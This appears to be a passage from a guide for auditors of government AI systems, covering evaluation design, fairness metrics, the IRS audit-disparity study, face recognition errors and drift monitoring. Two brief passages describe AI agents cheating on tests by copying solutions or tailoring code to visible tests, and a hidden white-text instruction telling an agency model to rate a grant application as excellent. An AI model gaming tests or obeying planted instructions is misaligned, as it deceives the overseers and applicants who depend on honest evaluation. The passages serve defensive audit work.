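GAO's framework calls for comparing the AI with conventional approaches on effectiveness, efficiency, cost, ethics and equity. Agencies often compare results from before and after they introduced a system, but this is weak evidence because the caseload, the law or the staff may have changed at the same time. It is better to give the same cases to both the AI and people using the old method, without showing either the other's answers.

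Suppose analysts check the same 200 records with personal data and find 170 of them, while the tool finds 180. Both found 160, the tool alone found 20, and the analysts alone found 10. Their totals differ only because of the 30 records that one found and the other missed. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about one time in ten, so the tool's lead could easily be luck. The combined result may be more useful: together they found 190 records, or 95 percent. An agency that replaced its analysts with the tool would miss the 10 records that only the analysts found.

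The comparison should also include wrongly flagged records and staff time. If the analysts wrongly flagged 20 records and the tool wrongly flagged 490, staff will spend some of the time the tool saves correcting its errors.

The fair way to test a tool that helps people rather than replacing them is to compare staff who have it with staff who don't. Evaluators call the difference uplift. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released in November 2026, covers how to measure it and is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST now uses in the titles of some of its AI publications.

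### Systems that write text

A detector's answer is either right or wrong, but a letter drafted by a language model can contain both correct and misleading sentences and omit a deadline. A correct answer can also be worded in many ways, so a program that looks for an exact match will reject good answers.

#### Grading the answers

Auditors can draw a random sample of a system's outputs and have experts grade them against written instructions. For an agency's replies to the public, the graders might check whether each statement is true and whether the reply answers the question and includes everything the person needs in order to act. They should mark serious errors separately from clumsy wording. At least two people should grade some of the same replies, so that auditors can calculate Cohen's kappa, as they would for labels. When graders disagree a lot, the instructions are often too vague,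 and the average grade means little.

If graders find no serious errors in 300 replies, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An agency that sends 500,000 replies a year could therefore still send about 5,000 with serious errors.

Another language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote them. Auditors can correct for some of this by having people recheck a sample of the replies that the grader passed. If the grader rejects 200 of 5,000 replies, the error rate appears to be 4 percent. If people recheck 400 of the 4,800 replies it passed and find 12 bad ones, or 3 percent, then about 144 of the 4,800 are probably bad. The true error rate is then closer to 7 percent, provided the 200 rejections were correct.

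#### Repeating the runs

Many language models give different answers to the same question, so a good result from a single run may be luck. If auditors ask a chatbot 100 questions ten times each and get 900 correct answers, the chatbot might always fail on the same ten questions, and the agency can then fix or block those topics. Or it might fail on every question one time in ten, which is harder to fix and harder for the public to notice.

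The thousand answers are not independent trials. Treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points. But if the chatbot always fails on the same ten questions, the auditors effectively have only 100 results, one per question, and the margin for other questions of the same kind is about 6 points.

In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, NIST deals with this problem by treating the questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as a sample from a larger pool. Its researchers used a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate both how hard each question is and how well each AI model performs. They tried it on 22 advanced language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The practical advice for auditors is to state whether a score describes only the questions asked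 or is an estimate for similar questions too.

A high average score can also conceal unreliable behaviour. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns of a gap between benchmark scores and performance in deployment. The Princeton researchers had measured 14 models with 12 reliability metrics in more than 500 benchmark runs.

#### Contamination and cheating

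Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This is called contamination, and it can let a model score well from memory. Auditors who cannot see the training data can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. If a model gets 92 percent on 200 published questions and 78 percent on 200 new ones, the 14-point gap is about twice the margin of error. The new questions might be harder, so auditors should have people who have seen neither set answer both to compare their difficulty.

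Tests that developers never see avoid much of this problem. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, runs volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so agencies can't use them to check whether a chatbot gets benefit rules right. Agencies can apply the same idea by testing systems on recent real cases they have kept from vendors.

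AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, can also exploit mistakes in the test. NIST calls it cheating when a model solves a task in a way that undermines what the task should measure. An agent asked to repair a program might find the published solution online, or change the program so that it passes only the tests the agent can see. Either would raise the agent's score without making it better at repairs. Auditors can catch some cheating by reading the log of an agent's steps, especially for its most surprising successes.

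#### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. For example, a grant applicant could use white text to hide an instruction telling the agency's language model to describe the application as excellent. A random sample of past applications would probably not include this trick, so auditors have to write test applications that do.

The rule of three does not apply to these tests because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and after 300 failed attempts may find one that works every time. Auditors should report what the testers tried, how long they had and what access they had, and should not convert the result to a failure rate. Holding a competition can produce a wider range of attacks, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes competitions as a unique way to assess the security of current systems. NIST (2026) published draft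 terminology that November to help people describe attacks consistently, with a focus on attacks against agents.

### What NIST recommends

NIST has published a lot on testing since late 2025, much of it in draft. The most directly useful document for auditors of language models is AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing. Written for developers, agencies that use AI and third-party evaluators, it covers how to set the objective and choose automated benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends checking that a benchmark reflects real use, guarding against cheating, taking care over a model's internet access, and reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

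NIST says in its announcement of the draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that benchmarks cannot meet every objective but can help when time, expertise or money is short. Most audit offices are in that position. A benchmark might be a reasonable way to rule out a poor model before an agency buys it, but it is not a substitute for testing the agency's own use case. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI bodies, published its own guidance on automated evaluations in July 2026. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or red-team a system, all of which auditors need help with.

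Two other NIST projects start from an organisation's own needs. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The assessment is a series of test events, a bit like a decathlon, that produces data on the qualities the organisation cares about. The method is meant to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an agent.

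The other project, ARIA, is a pilot that combines several kinds of evidence about a language model. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that it uses experts' annotations and feedback from human testers. The results go into what NIST (2025) calls a measurement tree, in which detailed measures feed into broader ones. A reader can trace an overall result down a branch to find what went wrong. The overall score depends on how someone decided to combine the branches, so auditors should look at the lower levels before they quote it.

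A formal standard will take longer. In July 2025, NIST outlined a proposed standard for AI testing that it would hand to private standards bodies. NIST intended it as a general framework that didn't prescribe test methods, because the methods were changing so fast. A year later, NIST still listed the standard as a draft outline.

This guidance can help auditors design a sound test, but like NIST's risk framework, it is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how good a system has to be. NIST may influence agencies more directly through its agreement with the General Services Administration. The agreement has NIST's centre support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a government platform that gives agencies access to AI models. The agency can still choose another product at that stage.

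### The tools auditors use

Auditors rarely write all their test software from scratch. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of the available audit tools. It lists 390 tools, found between August 2022 and September 2023, including software, frameworks, databases and other resources.

The team sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit, from discovering harms to advocating for change. It also held 27 interviews with 35 people who conduct audits or build audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies.

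Many of the 390 tools were for evaluating systems or managing standards. Far fewer helped with finding harms, communicating results or pressing for a response. Only 45 were for discovering harms, including a database of AI incidents and a toolkit from the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington state branch. The people interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own. They had trouble finding suitable tools, getting good data that nobody had tampered with, and applying consistent methods.

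Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners. Of these, 62 percent used existing software, such as the fairness toolkit AI Fairness 360, but only 7 percent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Two auditors using the same software could therefore carry out very different audits.

The paper's main conclusion is that evaluation alone does not hold the people who build and run AI accountable. Auditors also need independence, access to data, common standards, peer review and a way to get a response. New York's hiring law fits this conclusion, since an employer could publish a bad impact ratio and keep using the tool. But the study did not measure whether audits with better tools led to more changes. Its evidence is a catalogue of tools, nearly all in English and from Western organisations, and interviews with people the researchers mostly found through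 their own contacts. GAO already has several things these auditors lacked, including a legal right to records and a routine for following up on recommendations.

More tools have appeared since the survey ended. In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software that helps developers and users measure how much certain attacks degrade a system's performance. Dioptra is an evaluation tool, and evaluation was already the part of the audit with the most tools.

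Kim and colleagues tried to cover more of the process. Their 2026 prototype includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a scale for rating both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. They tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a private company's tool for tagging documents, then interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, and the method identified problems specific to each system. But the team that designed the prototype also ran both trials, so it is still unclear whether an inspector general's staff could get the same results.

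## Testing for unequal treatment and unequal error

A system can have a low overall error rate and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Suppose a benefits model wrongly flags 4 percent of valid claims, and a tenth of valid claims are filed in languages other than English. The model could be wrongly flagging 22 percent of those claims and 2 percent of the claims filed in English. Auditors therefore need separate results for each group, and they need to know which results should be equal.

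### Three meanings of "fair"

Auditors can compare groups on three kinds of measure:

- Selection rate: does the system flag the same share of each group?
- Error rates: does it catch the same share of true cases in each group, and wrongly flag the same share of everyone else?
- Predictive value: is a flag equally likely to be right in each group?

In an invented example, an agency uses a model to find benefit claims that contain errors. Groups A and B each file 1,000 claims. Half of A's claims contain errors, compared with a fifth of B's. In both groups, the model flags 80 percent of the claims with errors and 20 percent of the claims without them.

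| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 500 | 200 |
| Faulty claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

The error rates are identical, so by that measure the model is fair. But the ratio of the selection rates is 32 ÷ 50 = 0.64, well below the 0.8 rule of thumb used in hiring. People in Group A could complain that the agency investigates them much more often, and people in Group B that half of those flagged in their group did nothing wrong, compared with a fifth in Group A.

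### Why the measures conflict

Better software could reduce these gaps but probably not remove them. If a share *p* of a group's claims is faulty, and the model catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

- selection rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)
- precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose *r* and *f* are the same for two groups but *p* differs. The selection rates then match only if *r* equals *f*, which would make the model useless because it would flag correct claims as often as faulty ones. Precision matches only if the model never flags a correct claim (*f* is zero) or never catches a faulty one (*r* is zero). So if the true rates differ and a useful model sometimes flags correct claims, equal error rates rule out both equal selection rates and equal precision.

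Correcting one gap can widen another. The agency could lower Group B's threshold so that half of that group is flagged too. But the group has only 200 faulty claims, so at least 300 of the 500 flags would be wrong, and precision could not exceed 40 percent. To raise Group B's precision to 80 percent while still catching 160 faulty claims, the model could wrongly flag no more than 40 correct claims, or 5 percent of the group's correct claims, compared with 20 percent in Group A. If the groups were racial, using different thresholds would also treat people differently because of their race, which may itself be illegal.

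The true rates may be uncertain too. If staff have checked Group A's claims more thoroughly, they will have found more of its errors. Auditors can avoid this problem by having experts check a random sample from each group, including claims that the model did not flag.

### Who should choose the measure

The choice among these measures is partly a judgement about which mistakes matter most. The officials accountable for the programme should make that choice, within whatever limits Congress has set and after hearing from the people affected. They should record their choice and reasons before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure makes the system look best.

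Which measure matters most usually depends on what a flag does to people. If it freezes a payment, wrongful flags do the most harm, so the false-positive rate and precision matter most. If it offers a patient extra care, the main harm is missing someone who needs it, so recall matters more. Selection rates are useful when nobody has reliable information about the true cases, but they can't show whether a difference between groups is justified.

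Auditors should leave this choice to the agency. They can report all three measures, say which one the agency chose, and explain who is worse off as a result. If the agency never chose one, auditors should report that as a finding.

Each group also needs enough cases. The margin of error on Group B's 50 percent precision is about 5 points with 320 flagged claims, but it would be about 22 points with only 20 claims. Auditors who make 20 comparisons at the usual 95 percent level should expect about one apparent difference by chance.

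### Proxies

Leaving race out of a model does not prevent a gap between racial groups if other inputs, such as postal codes, act as proxies for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, lists proxies among five ways AI can discriminate unintentionally. The others are the choice of what to predict, the labels on the training data, the way people collect those data, and the choice of inputs.

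In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using its earlier admissions decisions as labeled examples. The program discriminated against women and people with immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the labels came from staff who had done the same.

To look for proxies, auditors can train a simple model to predict a person's group from the system's inputs. If it predicts much better than chance, the inputs contain proxies. The developers can then remove the suspicious inputs one at a time, retrain the system and measure what changes. The agency has little reason to keep the postal code if dropping it halves the gap between groups and barely affects accuracy, but the decision is harder if accuracy falls sharply.

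### Estimating race when the agency has not recorded it

An agency that holds no data on race, such as the IRS, cannot calculate any of the three measures by race. Auditors could survey a sample of people or match the agency's records to another source that includes race. They can also estimate race from names and addresses using Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding.

The method starts with the share of the population that belongs to a group, then adjusts it for each clue. About 12 percent of Americans are Black, so the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88, or 0.136. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. The odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.27, or a probability of about 77 percent.

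This calculation assumes that first name, surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption is often false, partly because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. The result is a probability, so it is much better suited to measuring differences between large groups than to identifying one person's race.

Even accurate probabilities of race can give the wrong gap in examination rates between Black and other taxpayers. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each. Each taxpayer in the first has an 80 percent chance of being Black, and each in the second has a 20 percent chance. The IRS examines 29 people in the first and 14 in the second.

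One method counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, and does the reverse in the second. It gives examination rates of 2.6 percent for Black taxpayers and 1.7 percent for others, a gap of 0.9 points. This estimate of the gap is too small if the IRS examines Black taxpayers more often than their non-Black neighbours, because the method attributes some of the Black taxpayers' examinations to those neighbours.

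The other method measures how quickly the examination rate rises with the probability of being Black. Here the rate rises by 1.5 points as the probability goes from 20 to 80 percent, which implies a gap of 2.5 points between 0 and 100 percent. This estimate is too large if, for example, the first neighbourhood is poorer and the IRS examines poorer people of every race more often. When both kinds of error are present, the true gap lies between 0.9 and 2.5 points.

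### The study of IRS examinations

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used both methods to study how the IRS chooses tax returns to examine. (The IRS calls these examinations audits.) The team included academics and employees of the IRS and the Treasury, so this was not a fully independent audit, but outsiders could not have obtained the data on their own. The study appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

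#### Data and method

The team analysed about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, of which the IRS had examined 780,627 in its ordinary work. They also used 71,878 examinations from 2010 to 2014 of returns that the IRS had selected at random for research. These random examinations show what the IRS would find on returns it did not already suspect, which ordinary examinations cannot reveal.

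To check the race estimates, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The estimates were reasonably accurate. The records also supported the team's use of the two methods to set lower and upper limits, for taxpayers overall and for those who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The evidence for the upper limit was weaker for people who do not claim the credit.

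#### The disparity

The IRS examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. By the lower estimate, it examined 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others. The results were similar for four other tax years and with other ways of estimating race.

Most of the gap was among people who claimed the EITC, a credit for low- and middle-income workers that can pay them even if they owe no tax. Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims but were the subject of 43 percent of EITC examinations, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. The gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In this group, the examination rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

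These examinations can be hard on people with little money. The IRS does most of them by mail, and about two-thirds of examinations of EITC claimants happen before it pays the refund. Someone who doesn't answer typically loses the benefits they claimed.

#### The cause

The IRS did not use race to choose returns, and a largely automated process chose the Earned Income Tax Credit cases. But the IRS examined Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so the total amount of unpaid tax could not explain the gap in examination rates.

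Elzayn and colleagues then used the random examinations to simulate other ways of choosing EITC returns. They kept the overall examination rate at 1.45 percent and changed only what they were selecting for. The rates below come from the method that tends to understate the gap.

| Returns the IRS would examine first | Black claimants examined | Other claimants examined |
|---|---|---|
| Those it actually chose for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
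| Largest actual underpayments of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underpayments of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on whether the goal is to find the largest underpayments or to find overclaimed credits. The EITC claimants who underpay the most tend to be business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, a mistake that is more common among Black claimants. Their lower marriage rates likely contribute, because an unmarried person often cannot claim a partner's child even if they help support the child.

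The prediction models probably widened the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 points, but with the simulated predictions it was 1.75. One possible reason is that birth certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father, so a blank field can act as a proxy for race.

Changing the goal would make each examination more expensive. An EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 to examine, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Total costs would rise nearly tenfold if the IRS examined the same number of returns, although the extra tax it found would exceed the extra cost.

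The evidence for the disparity is strong because it covers nearly all returns and holds up under several methods. The explanation is less certain because the researchers simulated how returns are selected for audit instead of publishing tests of the IRS's confidential models, though the simulation that targeted overclaimed credits came close to the real pattern. The study's only comparison was between Black taxpayers and everyone else. The researchers also could not rule out deliberate differences in treatment among higher earners, whose returns may be selected with more human judgement.

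#### How the IRS responded

In May 2023, four months after the first version of the study was released, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the study's conclusion. He also wrote that the IRS would not use race estimates to choose individual taxpayers for audit. That September, Werfel promised to substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*. The IRS (2023) also said it was developing alerts to encourage taxpayers to correct mistakes before an audit became necessary.

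The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) credited the IRS with introducing a new risk-scoring system and filling in missing data about parents, but the committee lacked the data to judge whether these changes would close the gap. The IRS had also blamed dishonest tax preparers for the gap, estimating that Black taxpayers made up 20 percent of EITC claimants but 26 percent of those who used high-risk preparers. The committee could not verify that preparers had contributed to it.

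The committee also found that government auditors had contributed to the problem. GAO, the tax inspector general and Congress had pressed the IRS to examine more EITC returns because the credit has a high rate of improper payments. An audit that measures only improper payments can therefore encourage a disparity that later auditors will criticise.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (May 2025) confirmed that the number of these examinations had fallen but concluded that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing racial disparity. The IRS had developed and tested two new selection models, but TIGTA reported that the IRS did not yet have results from its efforts. Fewer examinations would burden fewer families, but Black claimants could still make up the same share of those examined.

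GAO's *Tax Enforcement* also found that some of the risk scores in the program that selects EITC returns varied by sex, and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. More complex examinations also need money and trained staff. Congress gave the IRS about $79.4 billion in 2022, but GAO reports that later laws withdrew or blocked about two-thirds of it.

### The health-risk algorithm

The health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a similar problem with its prediction target, because it used spending as a stand-in for need. It therefore failed on predictive value, since Black patients had a higher risk of bad outcomes than White patients with the same score.

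An auditor who compared predicted spending with actual spending could have missed this failure, because the score might predict spending equally well for both groups and still understate how sick the Black patients were. To find the problem, auditors have to compare scores with a measure of health.

Black people were worse off in both cases because this model flagged too few of them for help and the IRS flagged too many of them for examination.

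### NIST's tests of face recognition

A face recognition system makes a false match when it treats two people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of one person. A false non-match might delay a traveller at an airport, while a false match could let an impostor through or lead police to the wrong suspect.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the agency measures both errors for each algorithm that companies submit. To test for false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is demanding because such people are more likely to look alike. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then compares the rates for 50 groups.

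The two errors have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on image quality, so poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can produce a gap between groups. An agency may be able to fix that gap. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

NIST found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms perform differently across groups, and this still holds for most of those submitted since. *Face Recognition* (Grother 2026), a presentation by a NIST specialist, reports results for one algorithm from March 2023. The algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or younger in about one in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72. Newer algorithms may do better, and some Chinese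 ones have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, so an auditor needs results for the exact algorithm the agency uses.

These differences matter more when the system searches a large database, because every photograph in it is another chance for a false match. In an example from Grother, the database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false-match rate is one in 100,000 for the first group and one in 10 million for the second, with no false matches between groups. If 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database pass the camera, the system will produce about 200 false matches for the first group and eight for the second. The first group makes up a fifth of the database but accounts for 96 percent of the false matches.

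Grother advises organisations to collect data on false matches during operation, avoid algorithms with large differences between groups, and raise the threshold if necessary. A higher threshold reduces false matches for everyone but increases false non-matches.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. The count does not measure how often such errors happen. The software was also not the only failure. In one case, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant even though surveillance video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

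### How federal policy on disparate impact changed

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. A practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but falls much more heavily on one group. Under the traditional legal test, a gap between groups does not decide the case by itself, because the organisation can try to show that it has a good reason for the practice.

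In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December, the Justice Department removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

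Other departments followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that in July the Education Department said school policies that disproportionately harm one group would count as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The health department issued a final rule ending its use of disparate impact under Title VI, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rolled back protections against lending discrimination, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a second lawsuit over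 that change.

#### The arguments on both sides

Supporters of the change say the old rules punished organisations for unequal results even when they treated everyone alike. In *Education Department Repeals Harmful Disparate-Impact Regulations Used To Undermine School Safety*, an article on a conservative opinion site, Bader (2026) argues that differing rates of school discipline exposed districts to federal action even if they enforced their policies neutrally. Supporters also worry that officials will adjust the numbers to avoid trouble.

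The example of Groups A and B partly supports this. The model had the same error rates for both groups, but its selection ratio was only 0.64. A cautious official could raise the ratio to 0.8 by ignoring 100 of the claims flagged in Group A, most of which contain errors.

Critics reply that intent is hard to prove and that harmful policies often involve none. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a model has no intentions and its developers may not know about the disparity. A federally funded state agency could use a model with a disparity as large as the one at the IRS and probably not violate a rule that covers only intentional discrimination. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies that have now abandoned it.

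Enforcement against intentional discrimination has also weakened. *Remedies Abandoned*, a Human Rights Watch report (Walk, 2026), found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75 percent of its attorneys and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had its lowest staffing in more than 40 years.

Supporters are right that a difference in selection rates does not prove unfairness, but that is a reason to investigate the cause, which requires measuring the difference first.

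#### What an auditor can still cite

The new Title VI rules affect organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and school districts. Title VI has never covered programmes that federal agencies run themselves, so an auditor of the IRS could not have cited it even before the change.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact test for employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The law also covers federal agencies as employers, and neither an executive order nor a regulation can repeal it. Auditors of hiring tools can therefore still cite the statute, although they have lost the federal guidelines behind the 0.8 rule. The Constitution and Title VI still prohibit intentional discrimination. If officials learn of a gap and do nothing, their inaction may be evidence of intent, but it does not prove intent by itself.

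OMB's rules still require agencies to consider effects on civil rights when they assess high-impact AI, and to monitor it for harm. An auditor can report that an agency did not do this without claiming that the system is illegal. Auditors can also cite the practices on bias in GAO's framework.

The agency's own purpose is often the strongest basis for a recommendation. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, tax returns chosen for the largest predicted underpayments had an average of $10,164 in unreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those chosen for predicted credit overclaims. An auditor could use those figures alone to recommend that the IRS reconsider its selection goal, even if no law required it to reduce the racial gap.

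## Auditing after deployment: drift, human supervision and purchased general-purpose models

When GAO examined how the IRS selects EITC returns, some of the risk scores had not been updated since 2001. Tax law and family life have changed a good deal since then, so even an excellent test from 2001 would be weak evidence of how well those scores work today. Auditors of a system in use need recent evidence and need to know who at the agency is collecting it.

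### Why a tested system can fail later

Data drift is a change in the cases that reach a model. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its sepsis tool will start assessing patients with weak immune systems, who may have been rare in its training data.

Model drift, also called concept drift, is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers. Despite the name, the model itself does not change. Suppose the tax model learned that large home-office deductions are usually wrong, and Congress then relaxes the rules on them. The returns look the same as before, but many that the model flags no longer need a correction.

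Auditors can look for data drift as soon as new cases arrive, because it is visible in the inputs. They need the correct answers to detect model drift, and getting those may take months if someone has to examine a tax return first.

A tool can fail without drift, for example if someone changes a threshold or a laboratory begins to report a result in different units. A successful tool can also distort the data used to retrain it. If nurses respond to a sepsis alert early enough, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks like a false alarm in the records. Developers who retrain the tool on those records would train it not to flag the kind of patient it had helped.

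### Measuring drift

The population stability index is a common measure of data drift. Auditors sort cases into groups and compare each group's current share of cases with its share when the agency tested the model. They multiply each group's change in share by the natural logarithm of its current share divided by its earlier share, then add the results across groups.

In this example, the groups are the tax model's low, medium and high risk scores.

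| Risk score | Expected share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.063 |

As a rule of thumb, analysts call a value below 0.1 small, one from 0.1 to 0.25 moderate, and anything higher large. Here the index is small, yet the high-risk group has grown by half. If the model scores 100,000 returns and examiners open every high-risk one, their workload has risen from 20,000 cases to 30,000. An agency whose only alert is set at 0.1 would get no warning of this increase, so auditors should look at the shares themselves and ask how large a change would matter to the programme.

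The index also doesn't account for sample size. If the current shares came from 50 returns, chance alone would produce a value this high about one time in five, but with 10,000 returns, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

Agencies that keep resetting the baseline can also miss a slow change entirely. If one percentage point of returns moves from the low group to the high group each month, a comparison with the previous month will never give a value above 0.001. After ten months, a comparison with the original test gives 0.063.

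Model drift can occur while the index stays at zero, as it might after the change to the home-office rules. To detect it, auditors have experts judge a random sample of recent cases, then compare the results with those of the original test. The samples need to be fairly large. If 48 percent of 200 flagged returns needed a correction at launch and 42 percent of 200 do now, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the decline could be due to chance.

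Experts have not settled on methods for much of this work. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, notes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI after deployment. Auditors would find it hard to fault an agency for preferring one measure of drift to another. GAO's framework does call for agencies to set a limit on acceptable drift, so auditors have a better case if an agency set no limit or ignored the one it had set.

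### Logs and alerts to ask for

| Record | What it should contain | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Date, reason, approver and test results for each release | Several releases rely on one old test |
| Settings | Every change to thresholds, filters and standing instructions | Nobody can explain the current threshold |
| Incoming data | Changes to sources, formats and definitions | A field suddenly goes blank and nobody follows up |
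| Alerts | The limit, who received each alert, when, and what they did | Staff close hundreds of alerts unread |
| Incidents | Errors and complaints, with the version in use at the time | Staff cannot tell which version produced an output |

Auditors can check a change log against the system's behaviour. If the share of returns flagged each day jumps from 3 to 4.5 percent overnight, the records should contain an explanation. If they don't, either the log is incomplete or the incoming data changed without anyone noticing.

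A system that has never set off an alert may be stable, or its alert thresholds may be too loose to catch anything. Auditors can find out by feeding altered data into a test copy and checking whether an alert reaches someone who knows how to respond.

### Testing human supervision

Human review of a model's output adds no protection if the reviewer approves everything. Agencies often cite human review when a model is questioned, and M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight of high-impact AI. In a hypothetical example, officials at a benefits agency review 10,000 recommendations a year from a model and can accept or override each one.

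The logs usually record when an official opened a file and when they made the decision. If reading a file properly takes six minutes and the typical decision takes 40 seconds, most officials are not reading the files. Long times are weaker evidence of careful work, because an official can leave a file open while doing something else. Checking whether officials opened the supporting documents also helps.

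The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If officials override 100 of 10,000 recommendations a year, or 1 percent, either the model is nearly always right or the officials accept many recommendations that are wrong. To find out which, the auditors have experts judge a random sample of recommendations without seeing what the officials decided. If the experts consider 8 percent wrong, the model makes about 800 mistakes a year, and the officials correct at most 100 of them.

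Auditors can also put cases with deliberately wrong recommendations into the officials' normal queue and count how many the officials catch. They have to remove these cases before any decision takes effect, and a manager who doesn't review cases should know which ones they are.

If the officials catch 45 percent of planted errors (27 of 60), but the override records suggest they corrected only 12.5 percent of mistakes (100 of 800), the planted errors may have been too obvious, or the officials may have heard about the test. Auditors can make the test more realistic by copying real mistakes that the experts found.

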